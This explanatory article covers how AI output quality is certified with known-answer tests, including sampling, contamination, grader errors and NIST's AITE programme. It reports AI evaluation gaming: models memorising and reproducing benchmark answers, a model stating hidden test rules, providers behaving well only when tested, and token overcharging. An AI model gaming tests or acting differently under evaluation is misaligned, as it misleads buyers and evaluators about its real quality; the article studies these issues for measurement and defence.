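# Certifying the quality of AI outputs with known-answer tests, and what changes when no answer can be verified

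## Why AI outputs need certifying, and what a known answer makes possible

Certifying AI outputs means having someone other than the seller measure how good an AI system's answers are on a defined task. This is usually done with a known-answer test, in which an examiner asks the system questions whose answers the examiner already has, then uses the number of correct responses to estimate how often the system will be right on other questions of the same kind. The test gives a firm number with a margin of error for some tasks, but very little for tasks where nobody can establish the right answer.

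Certification involves three parties. The provider is the company that supplies the AI system or its outputs, the buyer pays for the outputs and acts on them, and the certifier tests the system and issues a certificate. The certificate is a dated statement that a named system's average quality on a defined task reaches a stated level, and it includes the uncertainty in that average. Public bodies can do much of the certifier's work. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

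Suppose a manufacturer with 6,000 supplier contracts pays a provider for AI contract review. (The firm and all its figures are invented.) The system extracts each contract's renewal date, which is the day the contract renews for another term unless the firm has given notice. It also advises whether to sign new contracts from suppliers. A lawyer can check a renewal date by reading the contract, but reading it can't settle whether "sign" was good advice, and two experienced lawyers may well disagree about it. The firm can't tell whether either kind of output is good from how it looks, because wrong dates are formatted as neatly as right ones and bad advice is written as fluently as good advice.

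### Credence goods

Economists call purchases like this credence goods, meaning goods whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. Car repair is the standard example, because even when the car runs again, its owner cannot tell whether it needed the new part. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods to an older classification, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, trace to Phillip Nelson. The older classification had three categories: ordinary goods such as petrol, whose characteristics everyone knows; search goods such as clothes, which the buyer inspects before paying; and experience goods such as wine, which the buyer can judge after opening the bottle.

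The label covers two different problems. A car owner can see that the car runs but doesn't know what repairs it needed. Someone buying organic vegetables knows what they want but can't observe whether they got it. Dulleck and colleagues study the first problem. The firm with its renewal dates is closer to the second, because it wants a correct date and can't see whether it has one. The economists' results on repairs and medicine therefore carry over to AI by analogy, and the analogy is loose in places.

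People can check some AI outputs in seconds, so these outputs are not credence goods. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives this ease of checking as the reason chat, images and short pieces of code were the first AI products to spread widely. Reliability is often harder to check. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) explains that users can see a system's price, speed and interface, but often cannot confirm that an answer was correct even after using it. A program may fail only on rare inputs, and a legal recommendation may persuade a non-lawyer and still be wrong.

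Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, sort the resulting harms into undertreatment (the buyer needs expensive work and gets cheap work), overtreatment (the buyer needs cheap work and gets expensive work) and overcharging (the buyer gets cheap work at the expensive price). AI has a version of each. A provider can undertreat by answering a hard question with a small, cheap model. Overtreatment can occur because a buyer who cannot tell hard questions from easy ones may pay for the strongest model every time. Sarantinos (2026), in *The Graded Kilobyte*, a market proposal from the company Veltisto, says most buyers do this today. Overcharging is possible because many providers bill by the token, a chunk of text that may be shorter than a word. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, give the example of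 a model that produces "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider can report four ("Da", "ma", "s", "cus") and charge double, and the buyer, who sees only the word, cannot tell. The paper shows that providers have an incentive to do this, but not that any of them do.

Low quality can also win without any cheating. In the model that Zhang and colleagues build, a more reliable system is worth $v$ extra to each user but costs the user $\ell$ in slowness, and only a share $\lambda$ of users can understand the evidence that it is more reliable. On average, then, the market perceives its advantage as

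$$\Delta = \lambda v - \ell.$$

In an invented example, reliability is worth 10 and the delay subtracts 3, so the true advantage is 7. If one user in five understands the evidence, the perceived advantage is 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1, and the better system looks worse than its rival. If half of them understand it, the perceived advantage is +2. Reliable systems also cost more to build, and for some values of that cost both firms in the model sell the low-quality product, even though total welfare would be higher if one of them did not.

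Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that, in theory, the market can discipline sellers if a few conditions hold, one of which is that buyers can verify which treatment they received or the law makes sellers liable for inadequate work. Dulleck and colleagues tested this with 936 people trading in a laboratory market. Liability made a large difference, verifiability made at best a small one, and reputation did little. Competition lowered prices but did not make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable.

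A firm that uses AI to review contracts can write liability into its agreement with the provider. But to hold the provider liable for a wrong renewal date, someone first has to establish that the date was wrong. That error is harder to see than a garage's failed repair, which is obvious when the car does not start.

### Why experience is a poor teacher here

Experiments suggest that the firm is unlikely to learn the system's quality just by using it for a while, unless someone tells its users the right answers.

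In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time with one group of students and for the wrong answer every time with another. On the fifth question, it always argued against the student's own view. When students weren't told which answers had been correct, the assistant that had been right four times persuaded 90% of them, and the one that had been wrong four times persuaded 89%.

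A follow-up study assigned feedback at random and made the last question harder for the assistant to win by choosing one the student had already answered correctly and with high confidence. Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation gave in to the previously reliable assistant 67% of the time and to the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of feedback matters more for certification than the exact percentages, which come from undergraduates facing a model instructed to persuade them and can't be assumed to hold for organizations buying AI systems.

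Explanations do not help people judge AI outputs in the way known answers do. In *Advised by an Algorithm*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025) asked people to estimate the number of dots in an image, with advice from an algorithm that guessed too low because it sampled only the sparse edges. People who read how the algorithm worked followed it less but estimated no better, while those who saw the true number after each round improved. In a study closer to the contract case, *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that when people checked information an AI tool had extracted from documents, AI-written explanations made them faster but less likely to catch errors.

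### Marking a sample

A certifier can collect the missing feedback in bulk, before the firm relies on the AI system's outputs. In the invented case, it draws 400 of the 6,000 contracts at random, and two lawyers read each one and agree on its renewal date. The agreed date is the ground truth, which is the answer (or in other cases the checking procedure) that the parties accept as settling whether an output is correct. The 400 agreed dates form the answer key. The contracts and a scoring rule, such as "the date must match exactly", make up a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the outputs. The AI system then extracts the dates without access to the key, and a grader, here a short program, compares them with the key. If 372 match, the system scores 93%.

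That 93% is the benchmark accuracy, the share correct on these 400 contracts. The firm cares more about the generalized accuracy, the expected share correct over the wider population of contracts that the test represents. NIST, in its report AI 800-3, treats the two as separate quantities that need separate calculations. If the 400 were drawn at random, with every contract equally likely to be chosen, they are unlikely to be much easier or harder than the rest. The 93% is then a fair estimate for all 6,000, give or take two or three points, even though the lawyers have read only one contract in fifteen.

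The test does not rely on the provider's claims, and the certifier does not need to know how the model works or what it cost to train. If the provider has not seen the questions beforehand and cannot tell a test from an ordinary job, it can raise its score only by getting more dates right. To stop providers from behaving well only when tested, Sarantinos proposes slipping known-answer questions into live traffic, at a baseline of about 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. A provider that cannot recognise these questions has to treat every request as a possible test. The firm still has to trust the certifier and the two lawyers, but it no longer has to trust the provider.

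A benchmark certifies average quality over a task, not the quality of any single output. At 93% accuracy, roughly 420 of the firm's 6,000 renewal dates are wrong, and the test identifies only the 28 errors found in the sample. The average is enough for comparing two providers or for writing a liability clause under which the provider pays a penalty if audited accuracy drops below 90%. But it offers little assurance about a single contract worth millions, and researchers at Princeton, in comments to NIST, call accuracy "necessary but insufficient".

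### Three ways to know an answer

The renewal dates are an example of a stored reference, a set of answers that somebody worked out in advance and wrote down. A stored reference suits questions with one short answer, and all the work of making it comes at the start.

A certifier can also use a procedure to check whether an answer is correct, instead of storing the answer. To mark a program that sorts a list of invoices, the certifier runs it on some lists and checks whether they come out sorted. This requires no model program for comparison, and two programs that share no code can both pass. A proof checker, software that verifies each step of a formal mathematical proof, will likewise accept a valid proof that no human had thought of. A proof checker covers the whole proof, while a software test covers only the inputs that its author thought to try. If a procedure is complete and inexpensive,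 the buyer can run it on every output and hardly needs a certificate of average quality. Sampling is useful when checking is possible but too expensive to do every time.

Then there are answers that only time supplies. A mistake in tax advice may not surface until an audit, as Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice* points out. Catalini and colleagues make this wait a central part of what checking costs. In their model the cost of verifying a task is

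$$c = \frac{w \, t}{S},$$

where $t$ is the time until the truth comes out, $S$ is the checker's experience and $w$ is the wage that such experience commands. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, reports an error in milliseconds. A venture capital investment takes years to show whether it was a good idea, and all that time somebody is carrying the risk of an undetected mistake. Hiring a more experienced checker shortens the effective wait, but if the wage climbs faster than the skill, verification becomes dearer even as it gets quicker.

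Answers that arrive late are also often hard to interpret. Jones and colleagues note that the success of a job application or business decision depends on many things besides the advice, so a failure may not be the adviser's fault.

### When there is no answer to check against

Questions can lack a verifiable answer for quite different reasons, and a buyer who confuses them will look for the wrong remedy.

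Sometimes an answer exists but nobody has it. If the firm has lost the amendment that changed a contract's renewal date, the contract still has a correct renewal date. In other cases the answer could be found, but nobody will pay to find it. Checking whether any two of the firm's 6,000 contracts contradict each other would mean comparing about 18 million pairs, and no lawyer is going to read them all. Catalini and colleagues treat this as a question of budget, counting a task as verifiable when checking it costs less than the buyer is willing to spend. A larger budget or a smaller sample can make such checks feasible.

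Money helps much less when many answers are acceptable. Hundreds of wordings would do for a redrafted confidentiality clause, so a correct output need not resemble the one in the answer key. Adding more answers to the key can sometimes solve this. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses questions that each have several right answers and marks outputs against the full list. This was possible because the benchmark covers only six subject areas, where the answers could be verified against Wikipedia. Nobody can compile the full list of good confidentiality clauses. Without a full list, a grader can still use a procedure if all the acceptable outputs share some property that can be tested for, as working programs do.

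AI outputs are hardest to certify when competent people disagree about what is good. Of two lawyers given the same supply contract and the same facts, one might refuse to sign because the supplier's liability is capped too low, while the other signs because the factory needs the parts by June. Neither has misread anything, and further research would not settle the disagreement, which is over how much risk the firm should take. Benchmark builders tend to avoid such questions (the multiple-answer benchmark excluded every topic where the truth depends on opinion), but professionals cannot always do so. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), which tests models on life cycle assessment (the study of a product's environmental impact from raw material to disposal), found that some problems in the field have no gold-standard answer, only "a clear and appropriate argument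 within a given context". For tasks such as discussing pros and cons, it used rating scales instead.

A task is open-ended if no accepted answer or procedure settles whether an output is correct. Advising a firm whether to sign a contract with a supplier is one example. Later events do not reliably show whether the advice was good. Advice to sign may have been sound given what anyone knew that day, even if the supplier then goes bankrupt. If the firm declines, it never finds out how the contract would have gone.

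## Defining the claim and building the test set

The claim that a system is "good at contracts" is too broad to test. It covers both extracting renewal dates and advising whether to sign, and a high score on the dates is no evidence about the advice. "The system extracts renewal dates correctly" is better, but two honest certifiers could still disagree after testing it. One might use short typed contracts while the other uses scans with handwritten amendments. One might accept "March 2027" while the other requires the exact day.

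A certifier removes this room for disagreement by fixing the task, the population of cases, the scoring rule, the required level and the exact system before seeing any results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives similar advice in *Best Practice* (2026), its guide for outside testers. It advises them to define precisely what the test measures, state what it leaves out, and measure separate skills separately.

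The scoring rule should specify how blank answers count, because this can change the score considerably. Suppose a system leaves the date blank for 100 of 400 contracts and gets 285 of the other 300 right (invented figures). It scores 95% if the certifier ignores blanks and 71% if blanks count as errors. Ignoring blanks makes sense if the firm's lawyers will look up every missing date, but a provider that knows blanks are ignored can raise its score by leaving every difficult contract blank.

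The certifier records the model version, the company serving it, the prompts and the settings, and the certificate covers only that combination. The model's name alone is not enough because, according to the International Network, two companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. For instance, one may accept only shorter documents or store the model's numbers at lower precision. Outputs can also vary from run to run even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove randomness.

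People usually want to adjust the prompt before the test, and they need to do this on contracts outside the test set. If they try twenty prompts on the 400 test contracts and keep the best one, part of its lead will be luck on those particular contracts. The International Network's guide calls tuning on the final test data "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work.

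### Which accuracy the buyer needs

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the report that NIST numbers AI 800-3, formally separate benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Because outputs vary between runs, let $p_i$ be the chance that the system answers question $i$ correctly. For a benchmark of $n$ questions and a wider population $Q$, the two quantities are then

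$$A_{\text{bench}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_{\text{gen}} = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q}\,[\,p_q\,].$$

A certifier can measure the benchmark accuracy as precisely as it likes by running the system repeatedly on the same 400 contracts. If the outputs never varied, a single run would give the exact figure, 93%. But repeated runs don't show how the system does on the other 5,600 contracts. That uncertainty comes from which 400 contracts the certifier happened to draw, and only testing more contracts will reduce it.

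This can change a purchasing decision. NIST points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If one provider gets 372 of the firm's test contracts right and its rival gets 364, the first may not do better on contracts outside the test.

Benchmark accuracy is the right measure when the test contains every case that matters, or when the goal is to check whether an update broke anything that used to work. The firm needs generalized accuracy because it already has the lawyers' dates for the 400 test contracts and is paying for the dates in the other 5,600.

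Generalized accuracy always refers to some population, and how the certifier chooses test cases determines which one. Four hundred contracts from the London office support a claim about London contracts, but no statistical method can make them a sample of Warsaw contracts.

### Where to get test cases

Random draws from real use are the best basis for a claim about average quality, because they contain easy and hard cases in the proportions the buyer encounters. But they are expensive, since somebody has to establish the answer for each one. They also contain few rare cases and no contracts of a type the firm has not yet signed.

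Experts can write cases to fill those gaps, such as a contract with two amendments that contradict each other. But the mix of cases then reflects the experts' choices, so a system that scores 80% on their contracts may not score 80% on the firm's. Experts may also misjudge which cases are hard for an AI system. NIST estimated how difficult the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of advanced science questions, were for 22 leading models. The estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. The questions that are hard for models may differ from those that are hard for people, or the labels may have been wrong to begin with.

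A public benchmark costs almost nothing to use and comes with published scores for many models. But it covers only the material its builders could collect, which for contracts might mean documents from another country and another industry. Public questions also tend to end up in training data. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for designing assessments, instead starts from an organization's goals and builds tests to fit them.

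A program can also generate test cases along with their answers. For renewal dates, it might pick a start date, a term and a notice period, insert them into a template contract, and calculate the correct answer from those values. *BeyondBench* (2025) uses generated problems to test 101 language models on 44 algorithmic tasks in 117 variations. It uses 1,000 problems per variation for most models and 100 for proprietary ones.

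Programs like this start from a seed, a number that determines every "random" choice, so the same program and seed always produce the same test. *BeyondBench* used the seed 42 throughout, which lets other researchers reproduce its results but also lets anyone with the program generate the test in advance. A certifier can keep the test secret and still make it reproducible by choosing a private seed after the provider has frozen its system, then publishing the seed once the test is over.

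Generated contracts are only as messy as the programmer made them, while real ones have crooked scans, missing pages and renewal clauses that refer to missing schedules. A provider with a copy of the generator could also train its system on a million generated contracts. That would hardly matter for a task like sorting numbers, because a system that has learned to sort everything the generator can produce has more or less learned to sort, but a system trained on generated contracts may have learned only the templates. The firm can use generated and expert-written cases to look for faults, but the headline figure should come from a random sample of its own contracts.

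### Making room for rare, costly cases

A purely random sample can include too few of the most important contracts to measure accuracy on them well. Suppose 600 of the firm's 6,000 contracts have amendments, these include most of the expensive ones, and an amendment often changes the renewal date. (These figures and the ones below are invented.) A random sample of 400 would contain about 40 amended contracts. If the system gets 30 of those right, its measured accuracy on amended contracts is 75%, but with so few cases the true figure could easily be 13 points higher or lower.

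Stratified sampling fixes this. The certifier divides the population into groups, called strata, draws at random within each one, and takes more cases from the groups that it needs to know about. To get the overall accuracy, it weights each group's result by the group's share of the population:

$$\hat{A} = \sum_h W_h \, \hat{a}_h,$$

where $W_h$ is the share of all contracts that belong to group $h$ and $\hat{a}_h$ is the accuracy measured in that group.

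Suppose the certifier draws 240 unamended contracts, of which the system gets 228 right (95%), and 160 amended ones, of which it gets 120 right (75%). The overall estimate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 75% = 93%. Without the weights, 348 correct answers out of 400 would give 87%, which is too low because amended contracts make up 40% of the sample but only 10% of the population. The lawyers still read only 400 contracts. The margin on the amended group is about half what it was, and the margin on the overall figure hardly changes.

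An accuracy of 93% might have persuaded the firm to rely on the system for everything, but one wrong date in four on its most expensive contracts is a good reason to have a lawyer read those.

### Contamination

Using a known-answer test to certify quality assumes that the system has to work out the answers. A model trained on the test questions may have memorized the answers instead, a problem called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways this happens. Web scrapers collect the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Similar questions get into the example sets that developers use for later training. Some developers deliberately include the test in the training data. Removing exact copies from the training data is not enough, because paraphrases and translations remain.

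The clearest evidence on how much this raises scores comes from models whose exposure is known. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed results from small Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. For each model they compared its accuracy on familiar questions, $F$, with its accuracy on novel versions of the same questions, $N$. They then subtracted the same gap for a clean model:

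$$\text{inflation} = (F_{\text{model}} - N_{\text{model}}) - (F_{\text{clean}} - N_{\text{clean}}).$$

The subtraction matters because rewording a question can make it harder for all models. On HellaSwag, a benchmark that tests choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, even clean models lost about 21 points when the wording changed, and they would have looked contaminated without the subtraction.

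Training on the test questions raised scores by 19 points on average, though the gain varied widely between models. A single pass through the questions added about 6 points. Models that trained only on the benchmark's official practice questions showed no measurable gain.

Xiao and Cheng also ranked 47 public models, roughly from the Llama 2 generation to the Qwen1.5 generation, and found almost the same order on paraphrased questions as on the originals. They conclude that contamination mostly raises all models' scores together. That may reassure someone who only wants to know which model is best, but it doesn't help a firm that needs to know whether accuracy is above 90%, because inflation that preserves the ranking can still push every provider's score above that threshold.

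More recent models look less uniform. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) reports that models with similar scores can differ substantially in how far those scores reflect real ability. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four Chinese base models (models that have not yet had the later training that turns them into assistants) by giving them a few solved examples and a test question, then letting them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with the next questions in the test, in order and with the answers, and reproduced a typo from the original. It wrote out 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with the reference solutions.

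When the researchers gave no credit for questions that a model had reproduced, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first of the four models to last. Xiaomi's model lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek's 1.5 and Tencent's 1.3. ERNIE's 16.6-point fall could overstate the inflation in its original score, because it might have solved many of those questions without having seen them. It could also understate the inflation, because the method catches only word-for-word recall of a question together with its answer and can miss other leaks.

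### Defences against contamination

New questions reduce the risk that a model saw the answers in training, but only for a while. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, recommends checking a model's scores on problems that appeared after its training data ends. Some models did sharply worse on programming puzzles from after that date, although results on such subsets can be noisy. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether models could guess a hidden answer option. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on those from existing benchmarks.

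A new test can become less reliable once its tasks are published, because later models may train on them. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, relies on newly written tasks but does not withhold them after release, so its protection weakens with each later generation of models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls that older programming benchmark "increasingly contaminated". *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* presents DeepSWE as one of several replacements with problems unlikely to be in training data.

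Another defence is to test models on familiar and altered versions of the same tasks, and by November 2026 this had raised doubts about DeepSWE as well. The MaxxBench benchmark changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper gives no results for a clean model, so some of the drop could come from the altered tasks being harder. Even if none of it does, the drop would not prove that the models had seen the test, because a model can also come to fit a benchmark too closely by practising on similar tasks.

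The evidence about Kimi is more direct. One task in a different benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, is to harmonize a tune in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions give no vocal ranges, but the hidden tests check for them. When the researchers prompted Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it listed all four ranges. While solving tasks normally, it stated hidden rules of this kind on 9 of 63 tasks, according to an automatic judge, and its predecessor did so on only one.

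Comparing scores on original and altered questions can miss contamination if the altered versions are just paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng found that models trained on the paraphrased questions passed this comparison and were detected only with newly written equivalents, on which they scored about 33 points lower. A clean model for the correction can also be hard to find. In one dataset they examined, 9 of the 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to be free of suspicion.

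The remaining defence is to keep the questions secret. This is harder when the system runs on the provider's servers, because the certifier has to send the questions there, which gives the provider a copy. The certifier can forbid the provider from keeping the copy, use each question only once, or run the model on its own machines.

Because supplier contracts are private, the web poses little threat to the firm's test, but a free trial poses a greater one. If the firm's staff corrected the system's renewal dates during a trial and the provider trained on the corrections, the provider already has part of the answer key. The certifier should leave those contracts out of the test.

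### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026, NIST announced a testing programme called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). As NIST (2026) describes it, a data provider submits a dataset that nobody else can access, together with a task to perform on it. Model providers submit their models, and NIST runs them on the dataset in a closed environment and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for material that is sensitive but not classified.

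The programme began with three image tasks. In NIST's *Quantum Dot Control* (2026), a model is given a measurement from a tiny semiconductor device and outputs the probabilities that it shows zero, one or two quantum dots. In NIST's *Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026), a model decides whether a list of genetic variants matches an image of sequencing data. In NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026), a model decides whether three frames from a video show an emergency.

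By mid-August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* covered only one system, "Example Model 1", which NIST's *AITE Overview* describes only as an open-source model from autumn 2025. All three scores measure error, so lower is better. The last column, worked out from NIST's scoring formulas, gives the score for an answer that ignores the image.

| Task | Test cases | Example Model 1 (95% interval) | Ignoring the image |
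|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | at most 0.22, by answering one third for each state |
| Genome variants | 10,000 | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) | 0.5, by always giving the same answer |
| Public safety | 3,000 | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) | 1, by always answering "no" |

On two of the three tasks, the model did worse than it would have done without looking at the input. A reader who saw only the 0.27 could not know this, which is a good reason to report a simple baseline next to any score.

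The public safety result looks excellent, but it depends on how NIST weights the errors. The score is

$$P_{\text{miss}} + \beta\,P_{\text{false alarm}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}} \times \frac{1-P_{\text{event}}}{P_{\text{event}}}.$$

Here the $C$ terms are the costs of each kind of error, and $P_{\text{event}}$ is the assumed frequency of real emergencies, which NIST sets at 1% because they are rare. The published costs are 1 for a miss and 20 for a false alarm, which is a strange choice for an emergency service and makes $\beta$ equal to 20 × 99 = 1,980. One false alarm in 3,000 cases would then add at least 0.66 to the score. Since the score is only 0.069, either the model raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the emergencies, or NIST calculated the score with different costs from the ones it published. If the two costs were swapped, $\beta$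 would be about 5, and a score of 0.069 would allow for a few false alarms.

AITE handles secrecy better than representativeness. NIST chose the genome images from difficult regions, and the emergency videos are scripted, so neither score estimates accuracy in ordinary use. NIST says the results are not endorsements and should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks. A firm could in principle offer its own contracts as a dataset, but the programme is accepting very few new tests in its first phase.

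### A claim for the renewal dates

Here is the firm's claim in full, with every name and figure invented.

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | ContractReader 4.2, build 1187, on the provider's own servers, with its standard prompt and temperature zero |
| Task | Given a contract and all its amendments, return the next renewal date, or "none" if the contract does not renew |
| Population | The 6,000 supplier contracts in force on 1 December 2026, of which 600 have amendments |
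| Outside the claim | Advice on signing, all other contract terms, and any contract that starts after 1 December 2026 |
| Test cases | Random draws of 240 unamended and 160 amended contracts, all new to the provider |
| Cases for adjusting the prompt | 50 expired contracts from outside the 6,000 |
| Scoring rule | One run per contract; day, month and year must match the date the two lawyers agreed; a blank or a second date counts as an error |
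| Required level | Generalized accuracy of at least 90%, with weights of 0.9 for unamended and 0.1 for amended contracts |
| Separate figure | Accuracy on amended contracts; if it is below 90%, the firm's lawyers will read all 600 |

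## Checking the answer key and the grader

When the firm's test marks a renewal date wrong, the fault may lie with the AI system, the grading program or the answer key. Suppose the system returns "01/04/2027" and the program rejects it. The system may have misread the contract, which is a model error. The program may have read the date the American way, as 4 January, when the system meant 1 April, which is a grader error. Or the two lawyers who wrote the answer key may have overlooked an amendment, which is a benchmark error. These categories come from *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which also counts a question as a benchmark error if it is ambiguous or omits something needed to answer it.

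Mistakes in the key or the grader can also give a system credit it hasn't earned. If the system and the lawyers overlook the same amendment, their dates match and the program marks a wrong date correct.

### How graders and answer keys fail

*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine public benchmarks that test how AI systems apply written rules to cases. In one of them, from the legal collection LegalBench, the AI has to work out the tax a person owes. The grading program deletes decimal points before it reads the number, so it rejects an answer of $259,487.13 when the correct tax is $259,487, because it reads the answer as 25,948,713, about a hundred times too large. When Xiao and Cai fixed the program and regraded the same answers, the share accepted rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. The original program also rejected every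 whole number, even 0, when the correct tax was zero, as it was in four of the 96 cases.

Other graders were too lenient. In one office task, an agent has to tell each manager what some equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. The grader checks only the cost, and it gave full marks to test replies that gave the wrong budget decision. In a scheduling task that allows at most one hour between appointments, the grader accepts gaps of up to 24 hours.

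Errors in answer keys can be just as basic. In RuleArena, a tax benchmark, the form says to enter zero if a certain line is negative, but the program that produced the key left out this step. In one case, the key gives a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owes $703. Adding the step changed 27 of the 300 answers. Ansari and colleagues found a physics question that asks for the ratio of two quantities that can't be negative, yet the answer in the key is $-\sqrt{2}$. Another question asks how long an electron was in flight but gives no distance, speed or time.

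Some of these faults are easy to find. Xiao and Cai searched one benchmark for identical questions with different answers in the key and found 60 groups among its 11,545 test records. A system that always gives the same answer to the same question will be marked wrong on at least one record in each group.

Correct answers don't prove that the program behind an answer key is sound. In one tax case, the program counts a dependent father twice and omits his daughter, the taxpayer. Each exemption is $2,000, so the total is still the correct $4,000. A certifier who uses a program to generate contracts and dates should check its steps as well as its results.

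### Correcting a score for grader errors

If a certifier knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, it can work back from the measured score to the true accuracy. Let $a$ be the true accuracy. The false rejection rate, $FR$, is the share of correct outputs that the grader marks wrong, and the false acceptance rate, $FA$, is the share of wrong outputs that it marks correct. The grader accepts $1-FR$ of the correct outputs and $FA$ of the wrong ones, so the measured score is

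$$m = a(1-FR) + (1-a)\,FA.$$

Solving for $a$ gives

$$a = \frac{m-FA}{1-FR-FA}.$$

Suppose the measured score is 92%, the false rejection rate is 3% and the false acceptance rate is 10% (invented figures). The true accuracy is then (0.92 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.03 − 0.10) = 0.82 / 0.87, or about 94.3%. Out of 1,000 outputs, about 943 are correct, and the grader wrongly rejects about 28 of them. It wrongly accepts about 6 of the other 57. The measured score is too low because correct outputs far outnumber wrong ones, even though the grader is more than three times as likely to err on a wrong output.

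The same grader's two kinds of mistake cancel when $a = FA/(FA+FR)$, here about 77%, and a system with accuracy below that would get a score that is too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this pattern for language models used as graders, but the arithmetic is the same for a program or a person. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) attributes the correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test.

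In practice the certifier has to estimate both error rates from a sample of outputs, so the accuracy of the corrected score depends on the accuracy of those estimates. In the example, a false rejection rate of 5% instead of 3% would raise the corrected score from 94.3% to 96.5%. Doubling the false acceptance rate to 20% would have a smaller effect, lowering the score from 94.3% to 93.5%, because few outputs are wrong.

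Small samples can make the correction useless. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), it shrank the difference between two test conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2, but with only 48 checked rows per condition, the interval around the 3.2 ran from −14.6 to +19.7. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the grader's error rates on a film dataset rested on three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The paper keeps the uncorrected rates as its main result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the grader can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, because the correction's denominator is then small.

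Error rates measured on one provider's outputs may not hold for another's. For example, LegalBench's decimal-point fault would not have affected a model that rounded its answers to whole dollars, but a more precise model would have lost nearly all its credit. The certifier should therefore estimate the rates separately for each system.

The formula also requires people to work out the right answers without using the key, because otherwise they will repeat its mistakes. When they work this way, the two rates cover errors in both the key and the program. The formula still can't handle a contract whose renewal date nobody can determine, because no output for that contract is correct or incorrect.

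### An expert audit of physics benchmarks

Ansari and colleagues, a Yale-led team, wanted to know why leading models scored poorly on physics benchmarks even though physicists who used the models found them very capable. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on text-only questions from six benchmarks, all with definite final answers. Most scores are averages over four attempts per question.

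For four of the benchmarks, physics PhD students reviewed only the questions on which the grader had rejected every answer from GPT-5.6-Sol in a separate run. The team then dropped the flawed questions and retested the models on the rest. For the other two, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, experts reviewed every question they took on, whether or not the model had passed it, and repaired flawed ones where they could. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6-Sol. A dash means the team could not count grader errors because it had no original marks for individual questions.

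| Benchmark | What experts reviewed | Benchmark / grader / model errors | Questions before and after | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 failures | 86 / 4 / 8 | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 56 failures | 13 / 40 / 3 | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 failures | 26 / 48 / 0 | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% |
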